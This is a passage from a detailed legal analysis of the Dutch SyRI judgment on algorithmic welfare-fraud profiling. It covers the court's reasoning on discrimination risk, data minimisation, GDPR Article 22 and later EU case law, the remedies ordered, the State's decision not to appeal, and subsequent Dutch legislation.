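The court named no safeguard that would compensate for keeping the risk model secret. An obvious candidate is an independent body that examines the model in confidence, tests the indicators and reports on whether they work. This would address much of the State's concern about evasion and help to detect bias, but it would not help Resident A to discover that the tax authority still recorded her as married. The court's concern that people could not defend themselves (para 6.90) suggests that a compensating safeguard would also have to give individuals some way to correct errors,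 although the court did not say so.

### The risk of discrimination

The court considered transparency especially important because a risk model can have discriminatory effects, even if nobody intends them. It cited the Advisory Division, which had warned that analysing large datasets can lead to unjustified exclusion or discrimination. The Minister for Legal Protection had also acknowledged a risk of discriminatory effects in October 2019, when he wrote to parliament that profiling can wrongly attribute a characteristic to someone (para 6.91).

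The claimants' main concern was where the government used SyRI. Inspectors who look for fraud in areas with a bad reputation are more likely to find irregularities there than elsewhere. The results then reinforce that reputation and the negative image of everyone who lives there, including people without a risk report (para 6.92). Suppose two districts have the same rate of fraud, and inspectors visit 200 households in the first and none in the second. All the fraud they record will come from the first district, which will then seem the right place for the next project. The Inspectorate could adjust the risk model using the results of earlier projects, so the same distortion could enter the model.

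At the hearing, the judges asked why a high number of benefit claimants in a neighbourhood justified using SyRI there. They contrasted such neighbourhoods with Bloemendaal, one of the richest municipalities in the country. According to CHRGJ, the State's attorney conceded that the authorities usually had no specific evidence of more benefit fraud in the chosen neighbourhoods and treated the higher proportion of people on benefits as sufficient reason. This approach has some logic, because benefit fraud can only occur where people receive benefits, but it meant that residents came under scrutiny because of their neighbours' incomes.

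Philip Alston, then the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, supported the claimants with an *amicus curiae* brief, a submission from a non-party. Dommering thought this was probably a first in Dutch proceedings. Van Veen, whose project had helped to prepare the brief, writes that Alston became involved because the government had used SyRI exclusively in poor neighbourhoods. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Dutch SyRI Case*, Alston also linked his interest to trends in political debate about the welfare state.

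In his brief, quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Alston saw "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society". DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019) reported his view that SyRI appeared to discriminate against poor people and people from minority backgrounds. Both claims were tentative, and Alston had not seen the risk model either. The court mentioned his support for the claimants (para 6.92) but did not discuss the brief's arguments separately.

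The court held that using SyRI only in "problem districts" was not necessarily disproportionate or otherwise contrary to Article 8. But SyRI could process large amounts of data, including special personal data (the GDPR's term for sensitive information such as health or ethnic origin), and it used risk profiles. This created a risk that the system would unintentionally make connections based on bias, for example about lower socio-economic status or an immigration background (para 6.93).

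The court did not describe how the risk model could discriminate, but the list of data categories suggests one way. It included whether a person had to take part in a civic integration programme, which is required of certain immigrants. A model that used this information could treat immigrants differently without using nationality or ethnicity.

Bastiaans, Barkhuysen and Jak (2020), three lawyers who annotated the judgment, describe a similar effect in an Amsterdam system for handling residents' complaints. The system gave more weight to the word *klacht* (complaint) than to *teringzooi*, a coarse term for a mess. People in the south of the city used *klacht* more often, while people in the north more often used *teringzooi*, so the system favoured complaints from the south.

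The State pointed out that analysts at the Inspectorate reviewed every hit for errors. The court found this insufficient because the way they made the final selection was not public and the people concerned were not told about it. The only outside supervision in the legislation was general monitoring by the data protection authority after the event (para 6.94).

The court did not mention another reason for doubt. The analysts received only the cases that the model had flagged, so if it flagged too many immigrants, they would have had no similar, unflagged people to compare them with.

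The court found a risk of bias in SyRI and could not assess whether the safeguards had sufficiently neutralised it (para 6.94). It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. But the State had to justify the interference with private life, so the court's inability to assess the safeguards counted against the legislation.

Two other Dutch cases show why access to the indicators matters. The *2020 Global Review of Constitutional Law* recounts that in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority falsely accused about 26,000 families of fraud, the data protection authority investigated the system and found that it used variables such as dual nationality. In 2017, the immigration service's in-house lawyers advised it to stop using a risk model, and specifically discussed the model's indicator on the composition of company boards. In a later answer published by the Tweede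 Kamer, the government regretted that the service had not acted on this advice sooner, but said that the indicator had never affected a risk score. Neither case is evidence that SyRI discriminated, but in both, people identified a specific problem in a system they could examine, whereas the judges in the SyRI case could not examine the risk model.

### Who checked whether the data were necessary

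The court also found that the legislation paid too little attention to purpose limitation and data minimisation. It accepted that Section 64 of the SUWI Act described the purposes of cooperation specifically enough (para 6.96), but objected to the combination of those purposes with the large amount of data and the lack of a comprehensive, independent review beforehand (para 6.97).

The court repeated the Council of State's 2014 criticism of how broad the 17 data categories were (para 6.98). With such a broad list, the main limit on what data a project could use was the requirement that the data be necessary for the project's specific purpose, so it mattered who applied that test.

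Each participating body assessed only whether its own data were needed (para 6.99). A municipality might conclude that a project needed its housing records, the tax authority that it needed information on assets, and UWV that it needed employment records. All three could be right without anyone having checked whether the combined data revealed too much about the residents. The claimants argued at the hearing that combining the data could produce a very intimate profile of those residents.

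The State argued that the separate tests added up to a comprehensive review, but the court disagreed (para 6.100). It wanted a review of all the linked files together, before processing began, to decide whether the purpose of that project justified the intrusion. It added that the indicators and the risk model affect which data are necessary, and the legislation did not explain how these worked or how the Inspectorate had validated them.

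The government had addressed part of this problem in 2014. The Staatscourant records a warning from the Council of State that linking files without clear indicators could become a "fishing expedition". The government answered that whenever the Inspectorate designed a new risk model, it specified the type of fraud and justified the data it would combine. This came closest to an overall review, but it covered the design of a model rather than each project, and the Inspectorate was not an independent third party.

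The national steering group did not fill the gap either. Its advice was not binding and had no explicit basis in law, and its members represented bodies with an interest in fighting fraud. The Inspectorate sat on the steering group, could take part in a project and made the final selection for risk reports. The State said that different units performed these tasks, but it did not explain how it kept them apart, so the court could not assess whether the separation was adequate (para 6.101).

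The parties also disagreed about data protection impact assessments. The GDPR requires an organisation to carry out such an assessment before it processes data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The State had carried out one for the legislation as a whole and none for the individual projects (para 6.103). It relied on Article 35(10) GDPR, which makes an exception for processing regulated by a law if an assessment was already carried out when that law was made. The court agreed that this exception exists (para 6.104).

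The State's assessment dated from before the GDPR became applicable, and the court could not tell whether it met the new requirements. The State also failed to explain why, given how serious the intrusion was, it did not assess each project separately. The court noted that only five projects had taken place under the legislation (para 6.105), which makes it hard to argue that separate assessments would have been too much work.

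The court did not hold that the GDPR required an impact assessment for every project. In its conclusion on purpose limitation and data minimisation, it mentioned the large amount of data and the lack of a comprehensive and independent review, but not the impact assessments (para 6.106). It is therefore unclear how much their absence contributed to the outcome.

The State cited judgments of the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security disputes, which had accepted the linking of files to select people for inspection. The Hague court did not disagree with them, and repeated that using risk profiles for supervision is not in itself contrary to Article 8. But the earlier cases concerned a limited set of data and risk profiles justified by objective criteria. SyRI could combine many kinds of data from many sources, and the court could not see the criteria behind its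 indicators (para 6.102).

An alliance could have kept a SyRI project small by requesting only a few types of data and using indicators with a sound factual basis. The legislation did not ensure this, and it gave outsiders no way to check whether an alliance had done so.

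## The undecided GDPR claims, the order and the decision not to appeal

The Hague District Court did not assess whether the SyRI legislation also breached specific provisions of the GDPR, or Articles 6 and 13 ECHR, which guarantee a fair hearing and an effective remedy (para 6.107). It had already found that the safeguards fell short of Article 8, and that was enough to set the legislation aside.

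The claimants had invoked six articles of the GDPR (para 5.1).

| Article | What it regulates | What was at stake for SyRI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The general principles of data processing | Whether the legislation breached the GDPR's own principles, apart from their role in interpreting Article 8 ECHR |
| 6 | The legal grounds for processing personal data | Whether the SUWI Act and Decree provided a valid ground |
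| 13 | What an organisation must tell people when it collects data from them | Whether public bodies should have told people about later use in SyRI |
| 14 | What an organisation must tell people when it gets their data from elsewhere | Whether the Minister should have informed residents of a project area |
| 22 | Decisions based solely on automated processing | Whether a risk report was a prohibited decision of this kind |
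| 28 | Organisations that process data on behalf of another | Whether the Benefits Intelligence Agency needed a processing agreement |

The State had possible answers to several of these claims. Article 14 seems to fit SyRI well, because the Minister obtained all the data from other bodies, but it makes an exception where a law expressly provides for obtaining the data and contains appropriate measures to protect people's interests. The State could have pointed to Section 65, and the court would then have had to decide whether the safeguards were appropriate, much as it did under Article 8. Article 28 allows an "other legal act" in place of a contract, so the decree that appointed the agency might have been enough.

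*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) suggests three reasons why the court did not test the legislation directly against the GDPR. A human right may have seemed more persuasive than a detailed regulation. The claimants had concentrated on Article 8, as they confirmed at the hearing (para 6.38). And the court may have wanted to avoid a dispute about the GDPR's scope, since separate EU rules govern police investigations. The second reason has the most support in the judgment. The third is less likely, because the SUWI Act made the Minister the controller "within the meaning of the GDPR" (para 4.7), and the police could only receive risk reports.

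The court used the GDPR's principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation only to decide whether the legislation complied with Article 8 ECHR (para 6.106). The same article goes further than the judgment in stating that the court found a breach of those principles.

### Whether a risk report was an automated decision

Article 22 GDPR prohibits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

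Both sides agreed that linking files in SyRI was *profiling*, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour (paras 6.35 and 6.56). But profiling falls under the ban only if there is also a decision with no meaningful human involvement.

The claimants argued that a risk report met these conditions. Analysts at the Inspectorate looked at each hit, but the claimants said that merely removing false positives was not meaningful intervention, and that the recipients' later assessment of the report did not change this (para 6.57). The State denied that SyRI made automated decisions and said that, if it did, the exceptions applied (para 6.58).

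The court ruled only on the effect of a risk report. It held that SyRI was not aimed at producing legal effects, but that a report did have a similarly significant effect on the private life of the person it concerned. It relied partly on guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, the former advisory group of European data protection authorities. A report could stay on file for two years, the project's participants could use it, and the police and prosecutors could learn of it on request (para 6.59).

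The court gave no opinion on the remaining conditions or the exceptions. It considered them irrelevant to its review under Article 8, but counted the significant effect as one of the factors that made the interference serious (para 6.60). According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, this was the first Dutch judgment to discuss Article 22.

The court had an unstated practical reason for leaving the question open. It would have needed to know how the analysts selected cases to decide whether their involvement was meaningful, and the State kept that secret. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, offer a more general argument for the court's approach. They warn that debating a system's legal classification can distract from whether the government is justified in treating people this way.

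Still, a ruling on Article 22 would have been useful beyond this case. Many public bodies use software to select people and then have employees check the selection. These bodies need to know how much checking takes a system outside the ban.

### The question after *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The EU Court of Justice has since answered part of that question. *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

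The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the party that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because only the bank would be responsible for a decision, and it could not explain how the scoring company had calculated the score.

SyRI had a similar division of work. The Benefits Intelligence Agency ran the risk model automatically, and the Inspectorate worked with the hits. If its analysts passed on nearly all of them, a court could now hold that the automated scoring was the real decision. The State could no longer defeat the claim just by pointing to the human step that followed.

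But the analogy is uncertain in several respects:

- Nobody outside the government knows what share of the hits the analysts rejected. If they rejected many after a real examination, they did not draw strongly on the score.
- The Hague court found a significant effect for the risk report, which existed only after the analysts' review. It made no such finding for the earlier "potential hit".
- SCHUFA's score went to a separate company. The Benefits Intelligence Agency processed data on behalf of the Minister, and the Inspectorate's analysts also acted in the Minister's name.
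- A low credit score led to the refusal of a loan in almost all cases. A risk report led at most to an investigation, and the authority then needed other evidence before it could stop a benefit.

Even if Article 22 of the GDPR applied, the State could have relied on the exception for decisions authorised by law. That exception requires suitable measures to protect people's rights and interests, and the Hague court had already found the safeguards in the SyRI legislation insufficient under Article 8 of the Convention. The State would therefore probably have had more difficulty meeting the exception than disputing that Article 22 applied.

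In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the outcome could be. Resident A in the invented scoring example would learn from such an explanation that she scored 8 because the tax authority still recorded her as married, and that she would otherwise have scored 3.

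The ruling also requires a company that invokes trade secrets to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that case. The State did not give the Hague court the risk model, so the court had no opportunity to do this.

This ruling would not necessarily have helped the claimants either. It interprets the right of access in Article 15 GDPR, which they had not invoked, although Articles 13 and 14 use the same words about the logic of automated decisions. All three provisions tie this right to decisions covered by Article 22, so the first uncertainty, whether Article 22 applied, remains. Article 23 GDPR also lets a legislature restrict such rights to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security, which gives a government more room than a credit agency has. But the restriction must be necessary and proportionate,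 and the law imposing it must include specific safeguards.

### What the court ordered

The court declared that Section 65 of the SUWI Act and Chapter 5a of the SUWI Decree have no binding effect because they conflict with Article 8(2) ECHR (para 7.2). The declaration covered both in full, although the court considered some of the legislature's choices in them compatible with Article 8 (para 6.111). The order was provisionally enforceable, so an appeal would not in itself have suspended it (para 7.4). The State also had to pay costs of €3,250.51 plus interest (para 7.3).

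Formally, the declaration applies to NJCM, the Civil Rights Protection Platform, Privacy First and the psychotherapists' umbrella organisation, and to the people whose interests they represent. The court described Privacy First's support base as all citizens of the Netherlands (para 6.10), so the State could hardly have continued to use SyRI on anyone.

Section 64, which provides for data sharing to combat fraud in general, remains in force. The court held that, on its own, the section did not breach Article 8 (para 6.110). Public bodies can therefore still form alliances and must still give each other the data they need (para 4.6), but they can no longer have the Minister process that data in SyRI.

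The court dismissed everything else.

| Claim | Outcome and reason |
|---|---|
| I to III: declare the legislation and the data processing unlawful | Dismissed. The claimants had no separate interest in this after winning most of claim IV (para 6.113) |
| IV: disable the provisions | Allowed for Section 65 and Chapter 5a, dismissed for Section 64 (paras 6.110 to 6.112) |
| V: declare that the tax authority breached its duty of confidentiality | Dismissed. The claimants had not substantiated it for Section 64 and had no separate interest in it for SyRI (para 6.114) |
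| VI: disclose the risk models and indicators from G.A.L.O.P. II and Capelle | Dismissed. The claimants could go to an administrative court, and the ruling on Article 8 did not oblige the State to disclose the model to them (para 6.115) |
| VII: declare the processing unlawful for lack of a processing agreement | Dismissed. The claimants had too little separate interest and had not explained the claim sufficiently (para 6.116) |
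| VIII: prohibit data processing in SyRI | Not assessed, because the court read it as concerning only the two writers, whose claims were inadmissible (para 6.109) |
| IX: destroy all data collected for SyRI and prove it | Dismissed. The claim was too general and depended too much on individual circumstances for a class action (para 6.117) |

The court's reading of claim VIII is questionable. The judgment records that the claimants asked the court to prohibit the processing of personal data in SyRI, "or at least" the data of the two writers (para 5.1). The broader request did not depend on the two writers, and the court gave no reason for ignoring it, although the declaration left little practical need for a prohibition.

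The refusal of claim VI also limits what one can read into the judgment. The court's reasoning supports more openness, but the court accepted that other safeguards might compensate for secrecy (para 6.95), and it ordered no disclosure. The judgment therefore does not go as far as Appelman and colleagues, who conclude that governments must tell people about their involvement in such a system and their risk scores. The order covers only the SyRI provisions, and the court had said that risk profiles are not in themselves contrary to Article 8 (para 6.102). Privacy First therefore also overstates the result when it writes that the government had to immediately stop profiling citizens through large-scale data analysis.

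### Van Ark's letter of 23 April 2020

The day after the judgment, the House of Representatives asked the government how it would respond and whether it would instruct municipalities to stop using SyRI. State Secretary Van Ark answered eleven weeks later, in a letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020). After consulting the rest of the cabinet, she had decided not to appeal. SyRI could no longer be used in its existing form. No projects were running, no new requests had come in for some time, and the ministry would not process any new ones.

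Van Ark gave two reasons for not appealing. She welcomed the court's emphasis on the importance of fighting fraud and its acceptance of new technology for this purpose. She also wrote that an instrument must be effective, efficient and useful to the bodies that want to use it, and that SyRI had not proved itself on this point.

The court had accepted the need for the legislation without requiring evidence that SyRI worked. Less than three months later, the responsible minister's deputy conceded that such evidence was lacking.

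In the letter, Van Ark still supported data analysis. She wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards and to discuss SyRI's problems with the municipalities' association, UWV, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax authority, the Benefits Intelligence Agency and the Inspectorate. She would also involve other parties and experts, and look more broadly at risk models in social security. Meanwhile, risk-based supervision and cooperation in the national steering group for intervention teams had to continue. The steering group had overseen neighbourhood projects without SyRI for years.

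The organisations behind the lawsuit took the decision not to appeal as agreement with the judgment. They wrote to the cabinet that the government had indicated it could accept the court's opinion (Platform Burgerrechten, *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2020). Van Ark's letter supports a more cautious reading, because she accepted the outcome but added that what the right to privacy means for new technologies was not yet fully settled.

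### A final judgment with limited authority

Because the State did not appeal, the judgment is final and binds it. But this is a first-instance judgment that Dutch courts have no formal duty to follow in other cases. Neither the Court of Appeal nor the Supreme Court has reviewed its reasoning, including the step most open to criticism, the use of EU data protection principles to interpret Article 8 ECHR. A higher court could have upheld the judgment, giving it considerably more authority, or overturned it. By not appealing, the State accepted the loss of SyRI but avoided the risk of a higher ruling that would have affected its other systems.

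Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider the judgment's direct effects limited. The State lost little by having to give up SyRI, which had never found much fraud. The ruling depended on SyRI's particular circumstances, above all its secrecy, so another system might survive a legal challenge if the government were more open about it. The ruling also settles little about automated decisions, because the court did not know which technology SyRI used or how far it was automated.

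The two authors expected more from the judgment's indirect effects. The case drew wide attention in the Dutch and foreign media, and some members of parliament said afterwards that they should not have passed the SyRI legislation without debate. In 2021 the authors thought it was too early to tell whether politicians would be more careful with the next law.

### SyRI, the FSV blacklist and the childcare benefits scandal

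SyRI is easily confused with the FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or fraud signalling facility), an internal database in which the Dutch tax authority recorded people it associated with possible fraud. The tax authority shut down the FSV in February 2020, the month of the SyRI judgment. In 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million for processing personal data in the FSV unlawfully.

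In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority falsely accused parents and ordered them to repay their benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Parliament published its inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020.

The tax authority was one of the bodies that could supply data to SyRI, but the Hague court was not asked to rule on the FSV or the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had no statutory basis for the FSV list, whereas parliament had expressly provided for SyRI in legislation whose safeguards the court found too weak. The harm in the benefits scandal came from decisions that authorities took against families, while the SyRI judgment concerned the risks of a system whose effects on individuals remained largely unknown.

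### The Data Processing by Partnerships Act

By May 2020 the SyRI claimants were already objecting to another bill, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (*Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, WGS), which critics called "Super SyRI". It would create a legal framework for public bodies, sometimes together with private ones, to combine and analyse personal data.

The nickname is only partly accurate. As Appelman and colleagues explain, the bill covered partnerships against financial fraud, money laundering and organised crime, and for complex health and safety cases, and was not specifically about welfare fraud. They were concerned that the government could by decree add partnerships in other fields, including social welfare. They argue that this conflicts with the "special responsibility" that the Hague court derived from Article 8. In their view, if new technology requires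 a particularly careful balance, parliament should debate each use of it in its own context, and a framework law with later decrees prevents that. The Council of State had also advised the government in 2019 to propose a separate law for each sector.

The Senate asked for further advice, and in November 2021 the data protection authority recommended removing the power to add partnerships by decree. The government kept the power but, according to the explanatory memorandum on Officiële bekendmakingen, limited it to urgent situations and only until parliament can amend the act. Parliament adopted this restriction in an act of 26 June 2024, published in the Staatsblad as *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*. A permanent partnership against welfare fraud would therefore need an act of parliament, which largely meets Appelman and colleagues' objection.

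The Senate passed the WGS in June 2024. The trade magazine Computable reports that FNV and the National Client Participation Council, which both took part in the SyRI case, feared that it would lead to new benefits scandals. It also reports that people are notified when the organisations exchange their data, which the SyRI legislation did not require.

The act took effect on 1 March 2025, apart from two provisions that followed on 1 July. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) lists the four existing partnerships it covers:

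- the Care and Safety Houses, for complex problems such as domestic violence and youth crime;
- the Regional Information and Expertise Centres, which work against organised crime;
- the Financial Expertise Centre, which aims to protect the integrity of the financial sector;
- iCOV, which produces reports for tracing hidden assets that may come from crime or tax evasion.

Parliament can also object when the government adds certain participants to an existing partnership. Staatsblad's *Besluit van 24 februari 2025 tot vaststelling van het tijdstip van inwerkingtreding* (2025) describes how this worked for iCOV and the Financial Expertise Centre. For four weeks, one fifth of the members of either chamber could demand an act of parliament. A House committee asked questions, but neither chamber made the demand.

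### Removing SyRI from the statute book

Only parliament could delete Section 65. In December 2024, the government announced in a letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch Senate, that it would propose removing the SyRI provisions. The proposal is part of bill 36 799, whose explanatory memorandum, published by the Tweede Kamer (2025) in September 2025, discusses the deletion of Section 65 separately. Section 65 was therefore still on the statute book more than five and a half years after the judgment.

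The bill's main purpose is to help people who do not claim the benefits they are entitled to. It would allow UWV, the Social Insurance Bank and municipalities to process personal data to find these people, tell them about a possible entitlement and make it easier to apply.
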